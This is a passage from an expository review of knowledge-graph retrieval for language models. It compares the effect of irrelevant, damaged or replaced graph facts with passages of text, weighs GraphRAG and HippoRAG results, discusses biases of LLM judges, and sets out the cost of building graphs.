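The usual metrics are poorly suited to such an answer. KAPING's accuracy measure is unaffected by the additions. Under ROUGE-1, with "New Orleans" as the reference, only 2 of the answer's 16 words match, so its precision is 0.125. But "Alex Chilton died in New Orleans", which contains nothing irrelevant, gets only 0.33. Baek and colleagues decided against relying on exact matching and F1 for a similar reason, since both penalize full-sentence answers. They suggest developing a better way to compare sentences with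 one-word answers.

In the same study, graph facts made another model's answers much shorter. When Baek and colleagues measured speed on WebQSP questions with Wikidata facts, T0 generated an average of 15 tokens per answer with ten triples in the prompt and 32 with none. With a single triple, the 3-billion-parameter T0 took about half as long as with none, because the shorter answer saved more time than the longer prompt added. With ten triples, it took about as long as with none.

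The 3-billion-parameter T0's answers were more accurate as well as shorter with ten triples, with accuracy on the same questions rising from 24.6% to 49.9%. Much of the text that disappeared may have been padding or guesswork, but nobody classified it, so some could have been useful explanation. The paper doesn't report answer lengths for the other models. T0 also dates from 2021 and was trained on many standard language tasks, often with short answers, so a current chat model may respond differently.

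Arumugam and colleagues provide some later evidence on additions, though they used text passages as context. They gave four 7-billion-parameter models health questions from two collections, along with supporting text. A program turned each answer, its reference and the supporting text into small graphs and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. For every model and both collections, the answers were closer to the supporting text than to the reference. On biomedical research questions, for instance, Mistral-7B's answers scored 0.73 for similarity to the supporting text and 0.51 to the reference.

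Arumugam and colleagues interpret this as models elaborating on the context and adding content that the reference doesn't include. Part of the gap may come from the method, which matches each statement in the answer to the best candidate, because a longer text offers more candidates. The reference is also only one person's idea of a good answer. Some of the additions might be warnings or explanations that a patient would want, but someone would have to read them with the question in mind to find out.

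## What happens when irrelevant facts get into the prompt?

Irrelevant facts seem to do little harm to short factual answers as long as the prompt also contains the facts the model needs. In 2023, Baek and colleagues designed KAPING partly to keep unrelated triples from misleading the model, and their tests did find harm. But in those tests irrelevant facts often replaced useful ones. Later experiments separate the effect of adding irrelevant facts from the effect of leaving out useful ones.

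### Random triples in 2023

To see what unfiltered facts do, Baek and colleagues gave eleven models ten triples picked at random from those attached to the question's entities. Most models did better with random triples than with none. On WebQSP with Wikidata, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 38.3%, and ten of the eleven models improved. The exception was the largest, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which did worse with random triples on two of the three tests:

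| Question set | No triples | Ten random triples | KAPING's ten triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 67.6% | 60.6% | 69.6% |
| Mintaka, Wikidata | 56.3% | 51.6% | 56.9% |
| WebQSP, Freebase | 63.6% | 65.9% | 73.9% |

The random triples were at least about the right entity, and for 23% of the WebQSP questions on Wikidata, one of them contained an answer. A small model that answered few questions from memory could gain a lot from these cases. GPT-3 already answered two thirds of the questions from memory, so in the other 77% of cases the random triples could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. This doesn't explain why random triples helped GPT-3 on Freebase, where they contained an answer only slightly more often (25%).

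The wording of the prompt may have contributed. If the random triples came after KAPING's usual introduction, which presents the facts as meaningful, GPT-3 was following an instruction to treat useless facts as relevant.

Baek and colleagues also varied the number of triples. Most models did best with five or ten, and the OPT models got much worse with 15 or 30. Thirty triples include an answer more often than ten do (71% against 64% on WebQSP with Wikidata), so the OPT models were probably given the answer more often but used it less. Baek and colleagues suggest that irrelevant triples distracted them. The 2.7-billion-parameter OPT also took almost four times as long to answer with 30 triples as with none.

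The clearest harm came when retrieval missed the answer altogether. In those cases, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 did worse with KAPING's triples than models did without any triples. But questions on which retrieval fails may also be harder for the model, which would exaggerate the effect unless both scores cover the same questions.

### Bigger subgraphs and damaged ones

Dai and colleagues ran two tests in 2024 that come closer to separating the effect of extra facts from the effect of missing ones. In the first, they started with the answer path and added neighboring facts in stages, up to two links from the path. The accuracy of ChatGPT and two Vicuna models fell only a little as the subgraphs grew, and less than it did when the facts were changed from triples to fluent text.

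They then damaged the largest subgraphs. In one version they deleted entities at random, and in another they replaced them with unrelated entities, which turned true facts into false ones. Both kinds of damage could hit the answer path. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the results included these:

| Share of entities affected | ChatGPT, deleted | ChatGPT, replaced | Vicuna 7B, deleted | Vicuna 7B, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
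| None | 50.6% | 50.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| 90% | 19.2% | 17.6% | 13.2% | 12.0% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that false facts do more harm than missing ones and that larger models are less robust. Their results support both conclusions only weakly. On LC-QuAD 2.0, replacing entities lowered ChatGPT's score by at most about 1.5 points more than deleting them did, so nearly all of its loss there came from losing the needed facts. The gap reached about eight points on QALD-7, but that set had only 64 questions. ChatGPT lost more points than Vicuna 7B, but it also started higher. With 90% of the entities replaced, each model lost about two thirds of its original score on LC-QuAD 2.0.

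### Keeping the answer path and changing the rest

Canedo tested irrelevant facts more directly in 2026 by keeping the answer path in every prompt. Each prompt had 50 triples. The ones outside the answer path were at first true facts about nearby entities, and Canedo replaced a growing share of them with facts from another question's subgraph. For the question about who teaches the course needed before Machine Learning, this would mean keeping the two triples that lead to Ben Okoro but swapping the ones about Ana Lind and linear regression for facts about, say, a river in Peru. Four models answered all 125 questions under the strict prompt:

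| Share of other triples replaced | None | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Faithfulness | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.888 |
| Context precision, as Canedo counts it | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Answer F1 barely changed. The 95% confidence interval for the total change runs from −0.019 to +0.031, so a drop of more than about 0.02 is unlikely. F1 also stayed about the same on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph (+0.015, with an interval from −0.035 to +0.066), which is evidence against the explanation that the models already knew the answers and ignored the prompt.

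In calculating precision, Canedo counts a triple as relevant if it comes from the question's own neighborhood, even if it doesn't help answer the question. If only the answer path counted, precision would be about one half in all four conditions, because the path took up an average of 23 of the 50 triples. The experiment therefore compares nearby distractors with distant ones, and doesn't show what happens when a system removes distractors. Distant distractors may also be easier to ignore, since a river in Peru is a less tempting answer to a question about a teacher than Ana Lind is.

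The fall in faithfulness is small and hard to interpret. Canedo attributes it to models citing irrelevant triples more often. But the study counts a cited triple as faithful if it matches anything in the supplied subgraph, so an irrelevant triple from the prompt should count too. Either the models cited more triples that were not in the prompt, or the scoring program compared their citations with the original subgraph.

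### Adding more facts

Canedo also varied the size of the subgraph. In the first results, F1 was 0.591 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.649 with 50, but the three conditions covered different questions, so the higher scores don't establish that distractors help. The program had skipped any question whose subgraph was too small for the target size. The 25-triple condition had only 77 of the 125 questions, and none of those needed more than three hops.

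On the 77 questions that all three conditions shared, the scores were 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730. Canedo fairly describes this as no measurable effect of size, but the scores do fall, and the interval for the change from the path alone to 25 triples reaches as low as −0.075. In a separate experiment, the answer path alone scored 0.604 and the full subgraph 0.578. The first few dozen distractors could still lower scores modestly.

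The evidence is firmer for larger prompts. Increasing the number of triples from 50 to 200 changed F1 by +0.007 across all 125 questions, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.018. The added triples came from other questions, so this result also applies to distractors that have little to do with the subject.

### Replacing the whole subgraph

When Canedo replaced the entire subgraph, including the answer path, with one from another question, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under the strict prompt. Under the permissive prompt, which lets models use their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231.

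The 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. With the wrong subgraph, F1 was 0.551 on questions that a model could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions that it could not. A system built on private facts, like the college's timetable, would probably score close to the lower figure with the wrong subgraph.

Most of this loss reflects missing facts. With no facts and a prompt to answer "to the best of your knowledge", the models scored 0.299, only 0.068 more than with the wrong subgraph. That difference may come from the prompts, which were not the same. Two models did slightly better with the wrong facts than with none, including GPT-5, which scored 0.387 against 0.334. But Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost all of its score with the wrong facts.

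Canedo concludes that models do not detect a wrong subgraph and recommends controlling who can write to the graph. The advice is sensible, but the experiment only weakly supports the conclusion. Canedo attributes the near-zero strict score to models declining to answer, which is the right response when the supplied facts are all about something else. The experiment also did not include an attacker who chose false facts to look convincing.

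The tests also omit prompts that contain only part of the answer path, which is what a real retriever often finds. They compare prompts that have the whole path with prompts that have none of it.

### Distractors that could pass for the answer

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested more tempting distractors and partly broken paths. They made several versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0. One question is about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The intact graph leads from Paris to France to the euro. A second version adds the French franc as a former currency, a distractor of the same type as the answer. Another adds heavily connected entities such as Europe, and another removes a link from the path. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, chose among four options, including "Insufficient information to answer".

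With the whole graph in the prompt, the model answered correctly 62.8% of the time on intact graphs and 62.1% of the time on graphs with same-type distractors. This supports Canedo's result, and these distractors are much harder to dismiss than Canedo's.

The distractors lowered accuracy more when another program had to select the facts first. With RAPTOR, which organizes its material into a hierarchy of summaries and passes on only part of it, 62.2% of answers were correct on intact graphs, 56.3% with same-type distractors and 55.9% with heavily connected ones. A plausible explanation is that the distractors took the place of needed facts during selection. If so, irrelevant facts that do little harm in the prompt can still lower accuracy when they are in the graph the program selects from.

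Pham and colleagues then trained a small network to score each fact's relevance to the question, and put the scores in the prompt beside the unchanged facts. Accuracy rose to 69.0% on intact graphs and 66.6% with same-type distractors. Since the facts were the same, the model had evidently not been making full use of them, so irrelevant facts may reduce accuracy somewhat after all.

The relevance scores made the model less accurate when a link was missing from the path. The correct choice was then "Insufficient information to answer", which the model picked 55.4% of the time without the scores and 47.4% with them. In the currency example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France is still relevant when the currency link is missing, and marking it as relevant may make the model more likely to name a currency anyway.

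To fix this, Pham and colleagues added a check on whether the graph as a whole was sufficient. Accuracy on broken paths rose to 67.9%, but the system refused some questions it could have answered, and accuracy with same-type distractors dropped to 60.1%. The check may also work less well outside this test, because about 99% of the broken graphs contained an entity labeled "Unknown", which the network could have learned to recognize.

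### Why the results changed

Irrelevant facts look less harmful now than in 2023, and one likely reason is that models have improved. The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 test by Li and colleagues, who developed SubgraphRAG. They gave two models increasing numbers of retrieved triples, which added both needed facts and distractors. Llama 3.1 8B got significantly worse, while GPT-4o-mini improved. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) found a similar contrast with documents. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell as the share of irrelevant or inaccurate documents rose, and GPT-4o-mini's held up better.

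The other reason is that the older tests mixed two problems. When Baek and colleagues replaced KAPING's ten triples with random ones, they added irrelevant facts and usually removed the answer too. When researchers kept the answer path, as Dai and colleagues did in their first test, even models from 2023 performed fairly well. The OPT models are the main exception, since they got worse with more triples even though the larger sets were more likely to include an answer.

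For a system that gives short answers with a recent model, it therefore makes sense to include more facts when it isn't clear which ones matter. The extra triples still use tokens and may make a small model less accurate.

This advice does not extend to explanations and other long answers. Canedo's strict prompt asks for a short phrase or a list, and GRACE offers four fixed options, so a model can hardly go off topic. Suppose a student asks what to expect from Statistics I, and the prompt includes the room number, the exam date and the teacher's other courses. A model could use every fact correctly and still write three sentences the student didn't need.

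Researchers could test this without much difficulty by keeping the answer path fixed, varying the other triples, asking for a paragraph instead of a name, and having people mark the sentences that don't help answer the question. Until they do, the flat F1 scores are not evidence that long answers stay on topic.

### Removing poor facts from the graph

Another way to deal with irrelevant facts is to clean the graph before anyone asks a question. This especially suits graphs that a model builds from documents, because their loose links can lead a search to irrelevant passages. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about the impacts of climate change that retrieves passages on economic policy. In its tests, systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG found somewhat more of the needed evidence than a plain passage search, but the relevance of what they retrieved was only 37% to 55%, compared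 with 63% for the plain search.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, cleaned such graphs in two ways. They merged entities that seemed to be duplicates, such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models", until 40% of the entities were gone. They also had a language model rate each triple's reliability from 0 to 1, and removed those below 0.2. They tested the cleaned graphs with four retrieval systems on four document collections, and had a language model compare the answers with those from the original graphs.

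The judge preferred the answers from the cleaned graph in 50% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the system and the collection. Each figure comes from 125 questions, judged twice with the answers in opposite orders. Even if all 250 judgments were independent, chance could easily produce anything from 44% to 56%, and only three of the sixteen results are above that range. Still, fifteen of the sixteen favored the cleaned graph and the other was a tie, so there is probably a small benefit.

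It is less clear that the benefit comes from removing irrelevant material. The judge rated answers on comprehensiveness, diversity, how well they helped the reader, and overall quality. An answer with a lot of unrequested information could do well on the first two. After the 40% reduction, the prompts were about the same length for three collections and 22% longer for the fourth, because merged entities had longer descriptions. Merging also contributed more to the improvement than removing triples did, which suggests that the main benefit came from joining facts stored under different names.

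Some of the removals look like mistakes. The model rejected a triple that listed Turtle as a borrower in a financial agreement, on the grounds that turtles do not borrow money. It rejected another that listed Michael Scott as a defendant in a securities lawsuit, on the grounds that he is a character in the television series *The Office*. In legal documents, Turtle is more likely to be a company and Michael Scott a real person. The criterion in the prompt for this step was whether each triple belonged to "commonsense knowledge", which is a poor test for the specialist facts that a graph is often meant to supply.

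The merging also made errors. Zheng and colleagues describe the merges as generally reasonable, but their example shows naive Bayes and the support vector machine merged into the decision tree, although all three are distinct machine-learning methods.

### Attention and errors inside the model

A model can also answer wrongly even when the right fact is in its prompt. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They gave it 5,000 one-hop questions about movies, each with about 20 triples that included the answer path, and calculated two scores for every reply.

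One score is the share of the model's attention on the answer path minus the share on everything else. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next token. The other score is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for its answer and its vectors for the supplied facts. Li and colleagues propose that models go wrong when they concentrate attention on the answer path as a "shortcut" and give little to the surrounding facts, and when the answer's vectors become less similar to those of the facts.

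Both scores were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. The correlation was −0.05 for attention and 0.15 for similarity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one, so attention accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in correctness and similarity for about 2%. The differences between right and wrong answers are statistically significant, but with 5,000 answers even a tiny difference can be significant.

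Li and colleagues then divided the answers at the median of each score, and did the same for a set of two-hop questions:

| Attention | Similarity to the facts | Wrong answers, one hop | Wrong answers, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the path | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| More spread out | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Concentrated on the path | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| More spread out | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

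The one-hop results don't fit the shortcut explanation well. When similarity was low, 22.2% of answers with spread-out attention were wrong, compared with 10.9% of answers with concentrated attention. This makes sense if the answer path is the right place to look, since for a one-hop question it is the triple that contains the answer. The difference in attention was also small. By the paper's formula, the model gave the path about 85% of its attention in the spread-out group and about 88% in the concentrated group.

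The two-hop results fit the shortcut explanation much better, but on three-hop questions the group with spread-out attention and low similarity again had the most errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the role of attention varies with the task and treat similarity as more important. In both columns of the table, low similarity is associated with more errors at both levels of attention.

These results don't show that irrelevant facts caused the errors, because the researchers did not vary how many the model received. Li and colleagues also trained a program to detect wrong answers from the two scores. Given one wrong answer and one right one, it would rate the wrong one as more likely to be an error about 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of six other methods. But both scores depend on knowing which triples form the answer path, and the researchers used the correct answer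 to find them, so the detector as described would not work on a question whose answer is unknown.

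## Are graph facts better context than passages of text?

Most experiments on graph context, including OKGQA, compare it with no context. That can show that a model uses the facts, but not that the facts need to come from a graph. A model that receives (Statistics I, has teacher, Ben Okoro) may correctly name Okoro as the teacher, but it might have done as well with a paragraph from the college handbook, which would have made building the graph unnecessary.

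A fair comparison uses the same model and instructions and changes only the context. Both contexts should contain the same information, since otherwise the test mostly measures which source had the answer. They should also have a similar number of tokens, because a longer prompt has room for more of the needed facts.

The last two conditions, equal information and equal length, are hard to meet together because triples cover more facts than passages of the same length. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Prompting Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* that most triples take fewer than 20 tokens, so 1,000 tokens can hold roughly 50 triples but only about seven passages of 100 words.

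### Rarely mentioned facts

Huang and colleagues compared triples with passages on LTGen, a test about less prominent entities. They chose Wikidata entities whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 100,000 views a month, and had GPT-4 write questions and conversations from the triples about those entities. Four models then answered with no context, with Wikipedia passages, with Wikidata triples, or with both. The instructions were the same for every kind of context.

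The study measured coverage and hallucination separately. Coverage here is the share of replies that name at least one of the expected entities. For hallucination, a second model compared each reply with a reference reply and gave it a contradiction score from 0 to 1. These are the results for two of the models on the conversations:

| Context | GPT-3.5, coverage | GPT-3.5, contradiction | Llama 2 70B, coverage | Llama 2 70B, contradiction |
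|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 0.190 | 49.7% | 0.267 |
| Passages | 54.1% | 0.148 | 56.7% | 0.175 |
| Triples | 72.8% | 0.096 | 73.2% | 0.124 |
| Both | 71.7% | 0.092 | 72.9% | 0.104 |

Triples did better than passages on both measures with fewer tokens (for the Llama models, an average of 702 against 1,014). Adding passages to the triples lowered contradiction slightly but did not improve coverage. The paper's abstract calls the combination's effect on hallucination dramatic. That is fair compared with no context, but the improvement over triples alone was only 0.004 to 0.032, depending on the model.

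The comparison gives triples an advantage because GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikidata triples, so Wikidata always contained the answer. The passage collection included the Wikipedia pages of the same entities, but those pages may not mention every fact in Wikidata. LTGen is therefore good evidence that a graph helps with questions about its own contents, but weaker evidence that triples are a better form for the same facts. The earlier comparison of triples with documents by Dai and colleagues gave triples a similar advantage. Neither of the two measures detects irrelevant content.

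### GraphRAG and questions about a whole collection

When a program extracts the graph from documents, the graph facts and the passages come from the same text. Microsoft designed GraphRAG, the best-known system of this kind, for questions that no single passage answers, such as "What are the main themes of the college's course descriptions?" All 27 graph systems that Bonifati and colleagues classify handle specific questions, but only 11, including GraphRAG, also handle broad ones like this.

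*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) outlines how GraphRAG works:

1. A program extracts a graph from the documents.
2. A clustering method called the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities, with smaller communities inside larger ones.
3. A language model summarizes each community, starting with the smallest. Summaries of larger communities can draw on those of the smaller ones.
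4. When a question arrives, the model goes through the summaries in batches and rates how helpful each batch is.
5. The system keeps the most helpful material, up to a token limit, and the model writes the answer from it.

The final prompt therefore contains mostly prose that a model wrote in advance, not triples.

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, compared GraphRAG with an ordinary passage search and had a language model judge the answers. GraphRAG's answers were more comprehensive and more diverse, but the passage search gave more direct answers, meaning that they addressed the question more specifically and clearly. The researchers expected this because broad answers are usually less direct, and they used directness to check the judge.

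Directness is the closest of these criteria to relevance, and GraphRAG did worse on it. As in the tests of cleaned graphs, unrequested information could have raised GraphRAG's scores for comprehensiveness and diversity.

It is also unclear how much of GraphRAG's advantage over passage search comes from the graph. Edge and colleagues tested a method that summarizes all the source text in batches, without a graph. GraphRAG's highest-level summaries were competitive with that method, and the graph let them cover the whole collection with a fraction of the tokens. But that coverage, however it is achieved, may account for much of the advantage.

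### How order and length affect the judge

Using a language model to judge answers is convenient but can produce large false differences. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini compare two sets of answers from the same graph system, LightRAG. The two sets should have nearly tied, but one won 90% of the time because its answers were longer and came first in the judge's prompt. In a separate test that corrected for order, adding 25 tokens to answers of about 200 tokens could create a gap of more than 50 points.

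Zeng and colleagues then compared three graph systems with a passage search under stricter rules. The judge evaluated each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie, and the team repeated the whole comparison 25 times. They also had the system with the shorter answer write a longer one to match the length of the other.

LightRAG's developers reported a 66.7% win rate over passage search on a collection of agriculture textbooks, but under the new rules it was 39.1%. Part of that drop comes from allowing ties and using different questions, but LightRAG also lost to passage search overall. GraphRAG and a related system, FastGraphRAG, still beat passage search, though by less than 8 percentage points on average across three collections.

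Zeng and colleagues also replaced diversity with relevance as one of the criteria. On the one collection for which they give separate results, the graph systems consistently led in comprehensiveness, but they describe no consistent lead in relevance or directness. Matching the answers' lengths also makes the test less useful for detecting irrelevant content. If one system answers in three sentences and the other adds five unnecessary ones, the first has to expand its answer before the judge sees either.

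Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, found the same order effect in meeting summaries. GPT-4o judged the summary from GraphRAG's local search, which retrieves material around particular entities, more comprehensive 97% of the time when it came first and 12% when it came second. With the newer GPT-5.4 as judge, the figures were 44% and 12%.

Averaging the two orders reversed one of the original findings. GPT-5.4 rated answers from GraphRAG's global search, which uses summaries of large communities, as more comprehensive in only 3% of comparisons on one dataset and 8% on another, but as more diverse in 57% and 54%. Han and colleagues point out that their questions were mostly about particular people or events, while Edge and colleagues asked about whole collections. A summary of a whole collection can easily omit details such as what one person said in one meeting.

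### Which questions each side wins

For questions with known answers, Han and colleagues didn't need a judge. They ran each method on the same documents, with passages of about 256 tokens, and used Llama 3.1 8B to write the answers. The first two columns give answer F1 and the third gives accuracy:

| Context in the prompt | Natural Questions, mostly one hop | HotpotQA, multi-hop | MultiHop-RAG, multi-hop |
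|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 0.648 | 0.600 | 67.0% |
| Extracted triples | 0.343 | 0.250 | 41.2% |
| Triples with their source text | 0.503 | 0.426 | 48.5% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 0.630 | 0.617 | 69.0% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 0.545 | 0.452 | 64.4% |
| Passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 0.610 | 0.630 | 70.3% |

Passages did best on questions that need one fact, and two of the graph systems did slightly better on multi-hop questions. But on the multi-hop questions in NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, the scores were nearly equal, at 47.3% for passage search, 47.0% for local search and 47.8% for HippoRAG2.

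Triples alone came last on all three sets, the opposite of the LTGen result. The main reason is probably that the graph was incomplete. GPT-4o-mini had extracted it from the documents, and only about 66% of the answers appeared in it as entities. Retrieval then missed some of these. For HotpotQA, the retrieved triples contained the answer for 39% of the questions, compared with 89% for the retrieved passages. LTGen had the reverse advantage for triples, because its questions came from the graph. In both studies, the type of context more likely to contain the answer did better, so the results provide little evidence about whether the triple format itself helps.

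MultiHop-RAG also includes questions that the documents can't answer, for which the correct reply is that there isn't enough information. Accuracy on these was 96.0% with passages and 98.7% with triples, but 80.1% with local search and 19.3% with global search. Broad summaries may look relevant enough that a model attempts an answer they don't support.

Length explains much of GraphRAG's small lead on MultiHop-RAG. Its local search supplied 9,770 tokens per question, while the passage search supplied 3,631. Han and colleagues retrieved more passages to match the longer prompt and repeated the test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama:

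| Context | Overall | Questions about time | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, usual number | 65.8% | 25.7% | 56.3% |
| Passages, same tokens as GraphRAG | 71.0% | 43.7% | 59.6% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 71.2% | 49.1% | 60.2% |

GraphRAG's lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2 when the contexts had the same number of tokens. It kept an advantage of about five points on questions about time, so length doesn't explain all of its lead. Overall accuracy rose to 75.1% when GPT-4o extracted the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, but the better graph made no real difference when the smaller Llama wrote the answers.

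*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions into four types and tested seven graph systems on old novels and medical guidelines. The table compares HippoRAG2, the strongest graph system overall, with a passage search that reorders its results by relevance. The figures are accuracy scores, which combine how well an answer agrees with the reference answer on facts and how similar the two are in meaning.

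| Type of question | Novels, passages | Novels, HippoRAG2 | Medical, passages | Medical, HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Reasoning across facts | 42.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Summary | 51.3 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Creative writing from the source | 38.3 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 68.1 |

The results are similar to those of Han and colleagues. The graph made little difference on questions about single facts. It helped on questions that required reasoning, though much more for the novels than for the medical guidelines.

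HippoRAG2 uses its graph to find passages, then puts those passages in the prompt. Its prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, close to the roughly 900 for plain passage search. HippoRAG2's success is therefore evidence that a graph is useful for finding text, rather than that graph facts are useful as context.

Higher evidence recall (the same idea as context recall) doesn't guarantee better answers. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with reasoning questions on the novels, the original HippoRAG had a recall of 87.9%, against 64.5% for passages, but its answers scored lower, at 38.5 against 42.9. The material it retrieved was also less similar to the question (58.8 against 82.1).

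### Microsoft's figures for Foundry IQ

*Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* (Kore and Krishnan, 2026), a Vector Institute report published in October, presents graphs as a way to improve both accuracy and relevance, and uses companies' quarterly financial filings as test material. Accuracy and relevance need separate evidence. This also applies to the figures Microsoft published a month later for its search service, Foundry IQ.

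According to Microsoft's *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph*, adding graphs to ordinary retrieval improved evidence recall by 43% and reduced token use by 52% compared with ordinary retrieval alone. Microsoft is reporting on its own product and attributes both figures to "our example". Neither figure measures answer relevance. A shorter prompt may contain fewer distractions, but the token count doesn't show whether it does.

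Microsoft also reports that, on six kinds of question about financial filings, searching a graph of entities gave correct answers 93.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for passage search. The passage search found 72% of the needed facts on average, but it found all of them for only 26.8% of the questions. Missing facts matter for questions that involve counting. If Ben Okoro teaches four courses and the search finds three, the model will probably give the wrong number, however well it reads the passages.

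The test favors the graph because it consists of tasks such as counting, finding gaps and listing shared connections. It is probably also small, since the published percentages are consistent with a set of 46 questions, each run three times. Microsoft itself recommends ordinary retrieval when a passage directly contains the answer. The result is still plausible, because database queries are well suited to counting.

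### What a graph costs to build and keep

A graph takes longer to prepare than a passage search because extracting it requires many calls to a language model, while a passage search needs only an index of the text. On the MultiHop-RAG documents, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare the passage search, 7,702 seconds for the graph of triples and 5,560 seconds for GraphRAG. GraphRAG's local search was slightly faster than the passage search, but searching the graph of triples took about eight times as long as searching passages.

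The two methods differ even more in token use. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long texts, HippoRAG2 used about 187 million language-model tokens for the whole test, nearly all of them to build the graph. That is roughly 300 times the 0.6 million used by the passage search. Each method also used about 32 million tokens for embeddings, which are much cheaper. HippoRAG2 was more accurate than the passage search on questions about several documents (40.3% vs. 35.1%) but less accurate on questions about one document (33.8% vs. 37.5%).

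In *How knowledge graphs work in Foundry IQ*, Baeke (2026) describes building a graph on a smaller scale, from 246 invented documents about a consultancy. This first required an ontology that described each relation precisely enough for the extracting model to follow. The service then split the documents into 628 pieces and called a model once for each piece, which produced about 3,100 triples.

Later updates are cheaper because the service processes only new or changed documents. But somebody has to keep the names consistent. Baeke supplied a list of known entities. Without it, the graph would have treated "Amira" and "Amira El Idrissi" as two people. A count of Amira's projects could then miss some, which would defeat the purpose of using a graph for such questions.

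The work of building a graph can be spread over many questions, but some graph systems also use more tokens and time for each answer. Zeng and colleagues measured an average of 326,200 tokens and 26 seconds per question for GraphRAG, compared with 4,213 tokens and 12 seconds for passage search. FastGraphRAG used 16,529 tokens and took 9 seconds, so token use and speed depend heavily on the system's design.

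An organization that has both kinds of search can choose between them for each question. Han and colleagues used a language model to send factual questions to the passage search and reasoning questions to GraphRAG. On MultiHop-RAG with the larger Llama, choosing this way improved on the better single method by 1.1%. Putting both kinds of context in the prompt improved on that single method by 6.4%, but required running both searches for every question.

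The case for a graph is strongest where one already exists, such as a hospital's drug database or a college's course records, because the organization has already done most of the work. Where there are only documents, passage search takes less work to set up. Extracting a graph is easier to justify if users often ask questions that are hard to answer from passages, such as counts or questions that connect facts from many documents.
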